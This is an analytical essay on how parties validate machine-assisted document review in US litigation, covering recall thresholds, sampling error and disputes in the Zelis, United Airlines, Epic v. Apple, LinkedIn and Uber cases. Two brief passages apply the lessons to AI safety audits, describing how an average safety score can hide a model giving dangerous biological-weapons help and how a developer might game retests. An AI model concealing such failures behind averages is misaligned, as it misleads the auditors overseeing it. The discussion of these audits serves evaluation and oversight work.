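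The design follows the January 2018 order by Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert and Special Master Maura Grossman in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case, the subject of ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*. The order called for a sample of 3,000 documents. Guha and colleagues list later protocols that closely resemble the order.

### How far chance can move the result

The third sample uses 1,200 documents to represent 700,000, so each responsive document in it adds about 583 to the estimate of how many the classifier missed. With 24 responsive documents, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 9,000 to 21,000, which puts recall between about 76% and 86%. Sampling error in the other two groups widens that range only slightly.

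If the third sample contained 51 responsive documents instead of 24, estimated recall would be 70.3%, and with 52 it would be 69.97%, just under the threshold. So one lawyer's decision about one document could determine whether the party passes.

The 70% threshold applies to the estimated recall, with no allowance for error. If the parties had required the whole confidence interval to lie above 70%, the producing party in this example would have needed an estimated recall of about 76%, which allows at most about 37 hits in the third sample.

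Even so, the test would catch most bad reviews of this collection. If true recall were 65% and the other figures stayed the same, the review would pass only about 3% of the time.

The test is much weaker when responsive documents are rare. Suppose the review found only 8,000 of them, the human reviewers wrongly rejected none, and the classifier rejected 790,000 documents unread. Five hits in the third sample would give estimated recall of 71%, and six would give 67%. With five, the confidence interval would run from about 51% to 88%. A requesting party would want a larger sample here. The protocol lets a producing party ask for smaller samples if the usual ones would be too burdensome, but it has no similar clause for a requesting party that needs larger ones.

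### A blind reader on the producer's payroll

Blind relabelling prevents a lawyer from judging documents differently depending on which group they came from. A lawyer who knew that a document came from the classifier's discards would know that calling it responsive lowers the score, and might be tempted not to.

The test may not be fully blind, though. A lawyer who worked on the original review might recognise some documents and remember how the team labelled them. An unfamiliar document is also more likely to come from the unread group, which supplies 60% of the sample.

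The lawyer can also raise the score by reading the request narrowly, even without knowing where any document came from. A decent classifier ranks the obvious documents near the top, so the relevant ones it misses tend to be borderline. A strict reader will therefore reject a larger share of the missed documents than of the found ones. If a strict reading cuts the hits in the first sample from 320 to 280, but halves those in the other two, from 8 to 4 and from 24 to 12, estimated recall rises from 81.6% to 88.6%, although the review has not changed. The lawyer need not be dishonest, since people who spend months on one side of a case may come to read the requests as their client does.

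The requesting party could detect this only by reading the documents that the lawyer rejected. Under the protocol it receives:

- the recall calculation, with the estimate for each group;
- the identifying numbers of the responsive documents in the two rejected samples, 32 in the example;
- the responsive documents from the last batches of the review.

The producing party must say whether a document came from the last batches or the validation sample. It does not have to say whether a person or the classifier missed a particular document, though the calculation gives an estimate for each kind of mistake.

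The protocol does not entitle the requesting party to see the documents that the lawyer labelled non-responsive, of which there are 1,648 in the example. The requesting party can therefore check only the labels that count against the producing party. If the lawyer wrongly rejected 30 documents from the unread group, the true result would be a failure, and the requesting party would have no way to find out. Rio Tinto and Vale accepted the same gap in 2015.

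Confidentiality is a better reason for the gap than cost, because irrelevant files may contain trade secrets or patients' details. Reading all 1,648 documents would take one lawyer only roughly 65 to 80 hours at the 20 to 25 documents an hour that Oard and Webber reported. The parties could have let the requesting party's outside lawyers read a few hundred of the irrelevant files under the existing protective order, or used one of the methods that rely less on the producing party's honesty.

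### Why 70% creates only a presumption

A review that reaches 70% is "presumptively" valid and may stop. But the parties agreed not to judge whether a review is substantially complete by that figure alone, since a review above 70% may still be inadequate and one below it may be good enough. They must also consider the "novelty and materiality" of the missed documents, meaning whether they add anything new that matters to the case.

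Recall weights every responsive document equally, but an antitrust case may depend on very few of them. The insurers presumably hold vast numbers of routine records about out-of-network claims, while evidence that competitors coordinated what they paid might consist of a few emails. A classifier could find nearly all the routine records and miss the emails, and its recall would hardly change. Epic raised a similar problem in its lawsuit against Apple.

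The requesting party therefore reads the 32 missed documents. If they repeat facts it already has, there is little point in searching for the other 18,000 or so. If one of them is a message between two insurers about payment rates, there are probably more like it among the unread documents, and the 81.6% figure is no longer very reassuring.

This safeguard works best for important documents that are fairly common. If the classifier had rejected 50 crucial emails among its 700,000 discards, a sample of 1,200 would have about an 8% chance of including any of them. The requesting party would usually find nothing alarming and agree to stop. The party would then have to learn of the emails another way, perhaps from a witness or from another defendant's copy.

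Seventy percent recall is at the low end of what other parties have accepted. Guha and colleagues' collection includes a protocol from a case against LG Electronics that required at least 75%, and one from litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan that required at least 80%. In the *Peanut Farmers* antitrust case, the protocol described recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but "not the sole indicator" of one. No statistical rule sets these thresholds, so the parties have to negotiate them. The higher the threshold, the more documents lawyers must read to find each additional responsive one.

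The parties can also choose the wrong measure. The protocol in *Cerebras* sets a maximum elusion rate of 3%. The party in the Zelis example would meet that limit, with elusion of 2% among the unread documents. But suppose another party had found only 20,000 responsive documents and had also left 700,000 unread. Elusion of 3% would mean 21,000 missed documents and recall below 49%. That result would meet the elusion limit in *Cerebras* but fall far short of the recall required in *Zelis*. A minimum recall therefore protects the requesting party better.

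### What happens when the parties disagree

After the requesting party looks at the results and the missed documents, the two sides must meet to discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If estimated recall is below 70%, the producing party must review more documents and repeat the validation test. A party that can't reach 70% with reasonable effort may propose other measures. If the two sides still disagree about whether the review is complete or whether to repeat the test, they must promptly take the dispute to court.

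The presumption affects which party has to justify its position. At 75%, the requesting party has to explain why the missed documents warrant more work, while at 65%, the producing party has to do that work or explain why it would be unreasonable.

The requesting party also brings the judge better evidence than usual, because before the argument begins, the producing party must turn over a random selection of the documents it missed. The judge can read these documents and decide whether they matter without understanding the classifier.

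The parties did not limit the number of repeat tests, so a borderline review has several chances to pass by luck. In the main example, a review with true recall of 68% would pass a single test a little under a quarter of the time. It would have a better than even chance of passing at least one of three fresh tests if the extra reading between them found almost nothing. The requesting party sees the results of each completed test and could object. A limit on repeats, or a larger sample after each failure, would have removed the problem.

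An AI developer and an outside auditor could agree on a test, a passing score and a remedy before either knows the results, as the Zelis parties did. For a model that sometimes helps with dangerous requests, they might specify how to draw the test questions, the highest acceptable failure rate, and whether the developer must retrain the model or delay its release if the model exceeds that rate. Neither could then change the standard to suit the results. They should improve on the Zelis protocol by limiting retests and letting the auditor check the answers that the developer grades as safe.

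## United Airlines and Epic v. Apple: when a passing score misleads

The Zelis parties treated 70% recall as only a presumption, because a review can reach it and still be inadequate. Two earlier antitrust cases had given lawyers reason to worry about this. In 2018, United Airlines beat its agreed recall target by 22 percentage points, but about five in six of the documents it handed over were irrelevant. In 2020, Epic Games warned that Apple could pass a recall test while missing 43% of its responsive documents, excluding a single automated email.

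### Two sets of figures in one letter

Air travellers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of conspiring to restrain trade. In March 2018 the plaintiffs and United agreed how United would test its classifier. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the terms that September in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018). United had to reach at least 75% recall, and would aim higher if reasonable extra training could achieve that "with a reasonable level of precision". The two sides would discuss the final figure once training was well advanced. They set no minimum for precision.

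That omission mattered because recall does not measure how many irrelevant documents are produced. A party that produced its entire collection would have perfect recall. In *Da Silva Moore*, MSL's lawyers had promised to read everything the software selected and remove whatever did not belong. United apparently skipped that step and produced what its classifier selected, so the plaintiffs had to do the sorting.

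On April 27, one business day before the production was due, United sent the plaintiffs the classifier's recall and precision on the control set. As the agreement required, it also sent counts from a separate validation sample: the responsive documents the classifier had found, those it had missed, and the irrelevant ones it had marked responsive. The plaintiffs used these counts to calculate the same two measures.

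| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Control set, as United reported it | 85% | 58% |
| Validation sample, as the plaintiffs calculated it | 97.4% | 16.7% |

In late July, after two months of questions from the plaintiffs, United said that it had misreported the control-set figures and that the correct ones matched the validation sample, which meant the classifier had been this imprecise all along. Without that correction, the two rows look like results from one classifier at two different cutoffs, because lawyers who lower the score at which a document counts as responsive usually catch more of the responsive documents and many more irrelevant ones.

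United produced more than 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were responsive. At 58% precision, a production of that size would have contained about two million responsive documents. If United had actually achieved 85% recall and 58% precision, it would have produced only about 900,000 documents, some 524,000 of them responsive. The extra recall gave the plaintiffs about 76,000 more responsive documents, mixed in among 2.6 million more documents to read.

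### Six more months

The plaintiffs had 70 lawyers reading the productions. At 25 documents an hour, the faster of the rates Oard and Webber reported, United's 2.9 million irrelevant documents alone would have taken each lawyer about 1,660 hours, most of a working year. Delta, which also opposed any delay, assumed three documents a minute in its own estimate, about seven times as fast. The plaintiffs called Delta's analysis "preposterous".

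Both sides looked for a way to reduce the number of documents. United could have listed the documents it would have produced at a higher precision, but the two sides disagreed about how well that would work. The plaintiffs had software that could rank the documents by likely relevance, but they doubted that it would remove millions of irrelevant ones. The remaining option was for United to start again. In August the plaintiffs instead asked the judge for six more months.

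United replied that "Plaintiffs got what they bargained for," since they had always pressed for high recall and had approved a proposed recall of 85% without asking what precision came with it. Kollar-Kotelly answered that the agreement mentioned precision. United also argued that its April letter had told the plaintiffs enough to object immediately. This is a better argument, because the validation counts were accurate and the plaintiffs did not ask about the discrepancy until May 23. But United had put a wrong and more reassuring figure beside those counts, and corrected it only in late July.

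Kollar-Kotelly granted the six months in September and said she would consider no further extension. To change the schedule, the plaintiffs had to show that they had been diligent and that something unforeseen had kept them from meeting the deadlines. She found that they had shown both, and that the airlines would suffer little from the delay. She did not decide whether 16.7% precision was reasonable, a question she called irrelevant to the motion, or whether United had "dumped" documents on the plaintiffs, as they alleged. Guha and colleagues cite the case when discussing parties that flood an opponent on purpose. Kollar-Kotelly did not find that United had done so, and at one point she attributed the trouble to a "glitch". The plaintiffs had asked only for time, so they still had to pay their lawyers to read the irrelevant documents.

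A minimum precision requirement would have protected the plaintiffs. The Zelis protocol sets a minimum of 60% for TAR 1.0. United's mistaken figure of 58% would have narrowly failed it, and the true figure would have missed it by a wide margin. The plaintiffs also needed the validation counts sooner. If United had sent them a month before the deadline, it could have raised the cutoff or paid lawyers to remove irrelevant documents, but it could not do either with one business day left.

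### The email that filled most of Apple's production

Epic sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules, and discovery overlapped with suits by consumers and app developers in the same court. By December, Apple had produced about 3.8 million documents. Epic complained in a joint letter to the court that 2.2 million of these were versions of one automatically generated email. The email came from a service called iTunes Content Manager, which seems to send a short notice whenever iTunes content changes. Epic conceded that the emails might be "technically responsive" but said they had "no discernible value" for the case. Guha and colleagues quote the letter in their collection of protocols.

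Its objection was that these emails would make the recall test meaningless. Epic said that, on reasonable assumptions, Apple could exceed 75% recall overall while finding just 57% of the other responsive documents. The figures work if Apple found every one of the automated emails and everything else it produced was responsive:

| | Responsive documents in existence | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
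| Automated emails | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 100% |
| Everything else | 2.8 million | 1.6 million | 57% |
| Total | 5.0 million | 3.8 million | 76% |

The 2.8 million figure is 1.6 million divided by 0.57. Apple would have missed about 1.2 million documents and still passed a test with a 75% threshold. At the 70% threshold the Zelis parties later chose, it could have passed after finding slightly less than half of the documents that weren't automated emails.

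Epic had not measured the 57% but chose it to show what the test would allow, so the letter is not evidence that Apple's review was poor. The argument depends only on the 2.2 million emails, which Epic had already received and could count. Classifiers easily learn to recognise standard notices like these, so it is reasonable to assume that Apple's found nearly all of them.

The emails would also have made the sample less informative. In a test like the one in *Zelis*, which samples 400 of the documents marked responsive, about 232 would have been copies of the same iTunes notice. Lawyers would have spent more than half of their review checking that notice repeatedly.

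Removing duplicates, which most protocols require, probably would not have solved this. De-duplication software looks for identical copies, and each notice presumably described a different change. Guha and colleagues point out that simple de-duplication may also fail on many modified versions of one document, such as the successive drafts of an email saved by a backup system.

### The 2% rule

Epic asked for a rule that would bind both companies and keep such bulk emails out of any validation. The two companies had already filed three joint statements about validation in November, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Epic filed the letter on December 2. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson held a 59-minute hearing on December 9, gave some guidance, and told the companies to negotiate and file either an agreement or competing drafts by December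 14. They filed an agreement that day, and Hixson signed it the next day.

According to Guha and colleagues' collection, the order excludes from validation any document that makes up more than 2% of the dataset. Their article says the parties leave a set of documents out of the recall calculation if duplication or automatic generation pushes it above 2% of the total. The two accounts disagree about when the rule began. The collection presents it as the answer to Epic's complaint, while the article says the problem arose even though the rule was already in place. The collection's account seems more likely, since Epic would hardly have asked in December for a rule it already had.

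With the emails excluded from the calculation, Apple could miss only about 530,000 of the other documents and still reach 75%, instead of the 1.2 million in Epic's example. To make this change, the companies only had to agree on what to count. Apple did not have to withdraw the emails or retrain its classifier.

The rule is crude, though. If the total means the 3.8 million documents produced, 2% is 76,000. Twenty kinds of routine notice, each making up 1.9% of the production, would all stay in the test, even though together they make up 38% of the production. Epic could look through the documents it received and object to other padding, but that would not help it notice a kind of document that Apple's classifier had mostly missed.

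### When one kind of document goes missing

Guha and colleagues illustrate that problem with a company that holds 800 responsive technical reports and 200 responsive emails. Its classifier finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, which would satisfy most protocols, but recall is 87.5% for the reports and only 25% for the emails. If engineers wrote the reports and executives used email to discuss the plans at issue in the lawsuit, the opponent will miss most of that discussion.

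This can happen without anyone intending it. Emails tend to be short and full of abbreviations and misspellings, so they give a classifier less information. The classifier may also learn a shortcut that works in most cases. Guha and colleagues cite a study of software that read chest X-rays and often failed on images with no chest drain, a tube inserted as treatment. The software had apparently learned to look for the tube as well as signs of the disease. Its average score was good because many of the diseased patients in the data had already been treated, but doctors most need help with untreated patients.

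It is uncertain how often document classifiers fail in this way. In simulations Cormack and Grossman ran in 2015, a classifier that kept learning during the review, as in TAR 2.0, reached high recall on each part of a multi-part request. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this result but want tests on more kinds of documents, requests and software before anyone dismisses the problem. That seems fair, since researchers have often found the same problem in other uses of machine learning. Still, the simulations give a requesting party some reason to prefer TAR 2.0.

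### Better measurements or more disclosure

As a remedy, Guha and colleagues propose reporting recall separately for different groups of documents. The parties could divide them by type, such as emails and memoranda, or by the request they answer. If nobody knows in advance which groups matter, software can sort the documents into clusters with similar language. If a report then showed 76% recall for one cluster and 35% for another, the requesting party would know to question the results for the second cluster. The requesting party should also be able to read the responsive documents that the classifier missed and look for a pattern in them.

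They prefer this to opening up the whole process because they think the burdens of disclosure now outweigh its benefits. They do not accept everything defence lawyers say about "fear-based protocols", but they share Peck's worry in *Rio Tinto* that heavy demands discourage the use of TAR.

The two antitrust cases partly support them. The plaintiffs discovered United's imprecision from three counts, without seeing its training documents or software. Epic found the flaw in Apple's test by reading the documents Apple had produced. A correctly labelled seed set would not have revealed the problem in either case. But Epic also had to know what the emails were and why they were worthless, and it could not have learned that from a table of recall figures.

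A requesting party that wants a separate score for each of ten groups, each with a margin of five points, needs about ten times as many responsive documents in the sample as it would for one overall score. Small groups may not contain enough responsive documents. If the sample includes ten responsive emails from the finance department and the classifier found five of them, recall for that group could be from about 19% to 81%. Guha and colleagues concede that some groups will be too small to measure.

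When recall is measured for many groups, some will also look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 75% on each of 20 groups, and the sample contains 20 responsive documents from each. More than half the time, at least one group will have a measured recall of 55% or lower. A requesting party could cite that group as proof of a defect, so the parties would do better to name a few important groups before the test and take larger samples from those.

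No choice of groups protects against wrong labels. If a lawyer marks the missed emails as irrelevant, recall on emails will still look fine. The Department of Justice's antitrust lawyers address this in merger investigations with a model agreement that lets them review non-responsive documents too. A company that wants its merger approved has a strong reason to accept those terms, but a private plaintiff seldom has that leverage and may need a judge's help. Guha and colleagues suggest that judges with enough technical knowledge inspect more reviews in private, as Parker did in *Winfield*.

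### What deters a party from hiding behind an average

A producing party that tries to hide evidence takes a large risk. Courts can already punish lawyers and clients who alter documents or fail to make a reasonable search, and professional rules forbid concealing evidence. Guha and colleagues argue that deliberate sabotage of a classifier mostly falls under these existing rules. Sabotage is also hard to carry out successfully, because the classifier may recover as it learns, and even if it doesn't, the opponent may find the missing evidence by questioning witnesses or running further searches. They cite a patent suit between the chipmakers Qualcomm and Broadcom, in which Broadcom used search terms and depositions to uncover discovery abuse by Qualcomm.

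This reply works well against fraud but is weaker against a score that is true and uninformative. Guha and colleagues say that a party may report only an overall figure without risking sanctions, as long as it does not deliberately misrepresent its search. Apple would have broken no rule by counting its automated emails if the protocol allowed it. Guha and colleagues also note that courts rarely punish lawyers over discovery, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure who is complying, so the small number of sanctions is poor evidence that abuse is rare. They do not claim to know how common abuse is. They think it is too early to say whether courts need new rules. In the meantime, they want lawyers to write better protocols, including a promise of good faith that covers legal but misleading tactics.

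Other evidence helps most when the requesting party already suspects that something is missing. Epic could question Apple's employees about a meeting and ask where the emails about it were, but it would have had trouble asking about a project it had never heard of. Separate recall figures for each group help here because a low score for one group can give the requesting party reason to suspect a gap even when no witness has.

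An AI developer's average score can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions, of which 100 concern biological weapons, and gives dangerous help on 50 of those and on none of the rest. Its average safety score is 99.5%, even though it failed half of the questions that matter most. Rarer failures may not appear in the test at all. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely individual questions were to draw a harmful response from a model, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew. A model can therefore look safe in a small test and still give dangerous answers once millions of people use it. Auditors should agree with the developer beforehand on which kinds of failure need their own score, and ask for the counts behind each score early enough to delay a release.

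## FTC v. Uber and Schulte v. LinkedIn: when an opponent may look further

The airline plaintiffs learned of United's imprecision from counts that United had agreed to send them. A party without such an agreement has to ask a judge, and judges usually refuse "discovery on discovery", a demand for evidence about how the other side searched. Two magistrate judges in the Northern District of California ruled on such demands in the summer of 2026. On June 30, Laurel Beeler refused to make LinkedIn disclose three figures about its review. On July 2, Thomas Hixson, who had signed Apple and Epic's 2% rule, ordered Uber to hand over 300 documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

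### Three figures LinkedIn did not have to share

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn Premium allege that the company monopolized professional social networking and overcharged them. On May 15 LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings that it would run on the files of 19 people. It said Relativity aiR, a review tool built on a large language model, would then sort the matching documents. The subscribers asked for more detail eight days later, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. LinkedIn answered that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category. There were 204,444 documents to decide on.

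The subscribers did not object to a language model making those decisions. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls the order the first federal decision to accept the practice. Peck wrote the note with Reema Holz after leaving the bench for the law firm DLA Piper.

The subscribers did object to the search strings. They wanted aiR to read all 19 people's files, because a responsive document that matched no string would never reach it. Beeler refused because the subscribers had not shown that any string was too narrow, and the files of just two of the 19 people came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the subscribers return to court if the parties could not agree on changes.

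They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's decisions. Beeler refused for two reasons, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length. First, the case's order on electronic documents required a party to disclose only that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, the subscribers had not identified a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn produced. They had pointed only to the size of the population, which Beeler thought did not justify an "audit" on its own.

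According to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the parties negotiated the order in 2023 without language models in mind and never tried to amend it. Beeler applied the order to aiR by calling the tool a form of TAR, which it would not have been under the narrower definition in the Zelis protocol.

Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends her approach, arguing that a language model is just another engine in the same process of scoping, training, classifying and validating. That is right about validation, but LinkedIn had no training set for an opponent to inspect, so the validation results mattered more to the subscribers than they would have in an ordinary TAR case.

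Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) say in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that LinkedIn could defend its review because of the process around the tool, including sampling and validation. But the subscribers knew only that LinkedIn was taking samples and never learned what the samples contained.

### Uber's 10%

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, accuses Uber of charging people for Uber One subscriptions without their consent and making it hard to cancel (FTC, *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber Technologies, Inc*). By July the two sides had been fighting over evidence for months. In March, Atkins reported that the FTC had accused Uber of stonewalling and producing only 72 documents (*Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*, 2026). In June a magistrate judge said Uber "has been in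 nonstop violation" of a deadline for handing over data (Atkins, *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*, 2026).

Uber then produced about 18,000 documents from employees' files and said it was a quarter of the way through. The FTC calculated that the total would be 72,000 and called this "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that its estimate left out Slack messages and that the total would be closer to 156,000.

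The FTC also distrusted the share of documents that Uber was marking responsive, about 10%. Uber said its broad search terms had brought in many irrelevant documents. The FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly and training the classifier to do the same.

The FTC asked Hixson to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, and to order a random sample of the training documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive. He refused to change the target because Uber had to finish producing these documents by July 13, 11 days later. But he granted the sample, and eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* quotes his reasoning. Parties using TAR sometimes exchange their training sets and later their validation results, as MSL had agreed to do in *Da Silva Moore*. The FTC had no such arrangement and could not see how Uber's reviewers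 were labelling documents. Hixson wrote of the dispute over the 10% that there was "no real way to answer that question without data".

The parties also disagreed about where the 300 documents should come from. Uber suggested the output of its classifier. The FTC wanted the first seed set, to see whether the labelling had gone wrong from the beginning. Hixson chose the seed set, partly because Uber could deliver that sample by July 10, while a sample of the final output would have to wait until the production was complete. The 10% rate had hardly moved, so he also thought the reviewers had probably been consistent and the early labels would be a fair guide to the later ones.

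### The case both sides cited

Uber and the FTC both relied on *Winfield v. City of New York*, the 2017 affordable-housing case in which a production mistake exposed five wrongly labelled documents. Before deciding what the plaintiffs could see, Judge Parker had ordered the city to describe its training process to her in a private letter. The city objected that this information was its lawyers' protected work, but sent letters in September and October.

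Parker learned from them that the city had built its seed set from random documents and chosen examples, including the plaintiffs' pleadings and requests. It had run five full rounds of training and then a validation test. It had also given its reviewers all of the plaintiffs' requests and detailed instruction on the issues in the case. Parker had been looking for gross negligence and wrote that this was "far from it".

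A private reading lets someone neutral examine the process without revealing one side's strategy to the other. But Parker was relying on the city's own description, and the plaintiffs could not point out errors or omissions in letters they had not read. She later refused to release the letters. She also refused to make the city reveal the score below which it had discarded documents, though she encouraged it to share the score voluntarily.

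The plaintiffs had asked for samples from where mistakes were most likely: documents that scored just below the cutoff, and documents that scored above it but that the city's lawyers had then rejected. Parker's samples of 300 and 100 documents instead came at random from all the non-responsive documents. A random sample gives a fairer estimate of the overall error rate, but nobody would argue about most of the documents in it.

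Parker wrote that courts should not allow an investigation of the review process itself without good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to produce documents known to exist. She had found no gross negligence, but she still ordered the samples on weaker evidence: a large collection, a low rate of responsive documents and a few examples of human error. The city had produced about 12,500 documents after reviewing more than 100,000, a rate not far from Uber's.

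The higher bar applied again in February 2018, when Parker granted the city a protective order in a dispute over the plaintiffs' broad deposition notice. Nelson Mullins (2020) quotes her requirement that a party seeking discovery on discovery show an "adequate factual basis" for it.

Hixson took the 300-document figure from *Winfield* but went further than Parker in two ways. His order covered documents used to train the classifier, whereas hers covered non-responsive documents generally. In eDiscovery Today's account, he also relied on the 10% rate and the FTC's inability to see the labels, without mentioning any document Uber had clearly mislabelled.

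### The work-product objection

Uber cited *Winfield* to argue that its training documents were its lawyers' protected work product. Hixson pointed out that Parker had ordered the city in that case to hand over samples of the same kind of document.

He also thought the argument led to a result that "doesn't make any sense." If a lawyer's decision to mark an email non-responsive protected it by revealing the lawyer's thinking, a decision to mark it responsive would protect it too, and no party would ever have to produce anything.

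This is a good answer about labels, because an email that an Uber employee wrote existed before any lawyer read it, and the label reveals only whether somebody thought it fell within a request. But if lawyers pick the seed documents by hand, an opponent who sees the whole set might work out from their choices which subjects worry them. Parker cited an earlier ruling that protected, on this ground, a group of documents that lawyers had culled from a larger production. A random sample of documents marked non-responsive reveals little about the lawyers' concerns. Parker drew a similar line when she released samples of documents but held that the city's letters about its methods were work product.

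The objection will be harder to answer when the lawyer has written a prompt. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) advises lawyers to label their prompts as work product, and says that courts have not settled whether an opponent may see them. It is also unclear who may see what the tool writes about each document. aiR produces a score, a rationale, and a counterargument listing the assumptions or missing facts that might reverse its decision.

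An opponent can avoid much of this fight by asking for a random sample of the documents the model rejected. The LinkedIn subscribers could have asked for one, since LinkedIn's reviewers were already reading samples from each category.

### Why the FTC succeeded where the subscribers failed

| | *Schulte v. LinkedIn* | *FTC v. Uber* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed terms | Disclose any use of TAR | 75% recall; no exchange of training documents |
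| Sign of a problem | 204,444 documents to review | 10% responsiveness rate |
| Request refused | Elusion, error rate, number of reviewers | Recall target of 85% |
| Request granted | None | 300 non-responsive seed documents |

Neither set of terms entitled the requesting party to what it wanted. Beeler treated the 2023 order as the limit of what LinkedIn had to disclose about its review, at least until someone found a fault in the production. Hixson treated the lack of any exchange between Uber and the FTC as a reason to order one.

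ACEDS concluded from *Schulte* that a party will not get by motion the access it failed to negotiate. It contrasted the subscribers with the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, who had agreed to give each other nearly the same list of figures, and their prompts. Negotiating is safer, but the conclusion is too strong, because the FTC got by motion something Uber had not agreed to give, in the same district and two days after *Schulte*.

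The evidence explains more of the difference. The 10% responsiveness rate raised a specific question about one stage of the review, and the FTC proposed a small test that could answer it. The rate did not prove that documents had been mislabelled, and Hixson did not say that it did. The 204,444 figure is weak evidence of whether aiR was making mistakes, because it depends mostly on the search strings, which the subscribers had not objected to when LinkedIn disclosed them. They would have had a better case if they had known of a particular email that LinkedIn should have produced but didn't. Uber's earlier conduct may also have made its assurances less persuasive, though eDiscovery Today does not report that Hixson relied on it.

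Cost helps explain why Hixson granted one of the FTC's requests and refused the other. New York City told Parker it had spent over $350,000 to review just over 100,000 documents, or roughly $3.50 each. At that price, reviewing 300 documents would cost about $1,050. A higher recall target would have meant reading many more documents in the last 11 days.

But cost does not explain why the subscribers got nothing. If LinkedIn had already calculated elusion from its samples, it could have sent the figure at almost no cost, and it would have disclosed less than Uber had to. Beeler's findings about terabytes of data concerned the separate request to run aiR on everything.

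Perhaps a request for documents is easier to justify than a request for statistics. Beeler quoted the usual rule that discovery on discovery is "typically not relevant to the merits". An elusion rate could never help the subscribers prove that LinkedIn was a monopolist, whereas any wrongly labelled email in the FTC's sample might be evidence against Uber. But Hixson did not give this reason, and the two judges may simply have had different instincts. His remark about needing data would have applied just as well to LinkedIn's review.

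### What 300 documents can show

Suppose Uber's reviewers labelled 1,000 seed documents, marking 100 responsive and 900 non-responsive. The 100 are correct, but some of the 900 are wrong. The table gives the chance that a random sample of 300 documents marked non-responsive would miss every error, treating the pool as much larger than the sample.

| Share of non-responsive labels that are wrong | Errors expected in 300 | Chance of seeing none | Share of responsive documents that the reviewers recognised |
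|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 22% | 96% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 2% | 6 | 0.2% | 85% |
| 5% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million | 69% |

The chance of seeing no errors in the sample is 0.99^300 if the error rate is 1% and 0.95^300 if it is 5%, so the sample is large enough for the FTC's purpose. If Uber's reviewers read the requests so narrowly that they rejected a third of the responsive documents, the FTC would almost certainly find out. If they got one label in 200 wrong, the FTC might not find out, but it would have little reason to object.

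As in the Zelis test, a narrow reading of the requests would also inflate the recall figure. In the last row of the table, the reviewers recognise 69% of the responsive documents. If they label the validation sample the same way, and the classifier finds none of the kinds of document they reject, a reported recall of 75% would correspond to a true recall of about 52%. Raising the target to 85% would raise true recall only to about 59%. So if the FTC's suspicion was right, the request that Hixson granted was more useful than the one he refused.

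Some of the errors will be matters of opinion. The FTC has reasons to read its requests broadly, and it may dispute labels that a neutral lawyer would accept. A judge could read fifteen disputed documents in less than an hour, so these disagreements should be manageable. Timing is a bigger problem. Hixson said he could order Uber to retrain its classifier if the sample showed bad training, but Uber had until July 10 to deliver the sample, only three days before the deadline for the whole production.

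The sample also tests only the labels, so a clean result could give the FTC the "false comfort" that Grossman and Cormack warned about. Uber's proposed sample, drawn from the classifier's output, would have tested the finished review better, but it would have come after the production, when a fault would cost more to fix. Hixson could have ordered both samples, since the second would have cost about as little as the first.

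### Proving a failure before seeing the data

Under Beeler's order, as ComplexDiscovery points out, an opponent must show a specific gap in the production before it can get an elusion figure. The opponent therefore has to show that the search failed without the figures that would reveal a failure.

Judges did not always insist on this. *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, by Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, describes an earlier period in which courts answered complaints about the opacity of TAR by demanding cooperation and extensive disclosure, sometimes including the training documents. Commentators then raised the concern about cost that Peck had voiced in *Rio Tinto*, and courts became more deferential. A few presumed that a TAR process was sound unless the opponent had "specific, tangible, evidence-based indicia" of a material failure.

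The rule that Beeler applied came from a different kind of dispute. In *Taylor v. Google*, as the lawyer Michael Berman (2024) recounts, the plaintiffs wanted to know whether Google had preserved certain employees' chat messages. The court found no factual basis for thinking that relevant messages had disappeared. To answer such questions, a company's staff may have to testify under oath about what they kept and when, and each answer can lead to another question. Parker, quoting earlier decisions, warned in 2018 that this could prolong discovery "ad infinitum". Any party can say that it expected more documents than it received, so if suspicion were enough, nearly every case would include a separate dispute about the search.

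These are good reasons to limit depositions about a search, but weaker reasons to withhold the result of a test that the producing party has already run. Disclosing the result requires no testimony, and a single percentage reveals almost nothing about strategy. A better argument for secrecy is that a party may test less carefully if it must show its opponent a bad result. Requiring every party to run the same test would address this, because a party could no longer avoid a bad result by choosing not to test.

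ComplexDiscovery suggests that requesting parties compare the production with other sources and track missing people and conversations, though this mostly helps with subjects they already know about. The standard for allowing further inquiry also varies. *Courts Reject Speculative Requests for Discovery on Discovery* quotes one court that would allow it where there is "reasonable doubt" about a party's response, which is easier to show than a specific deficiency.

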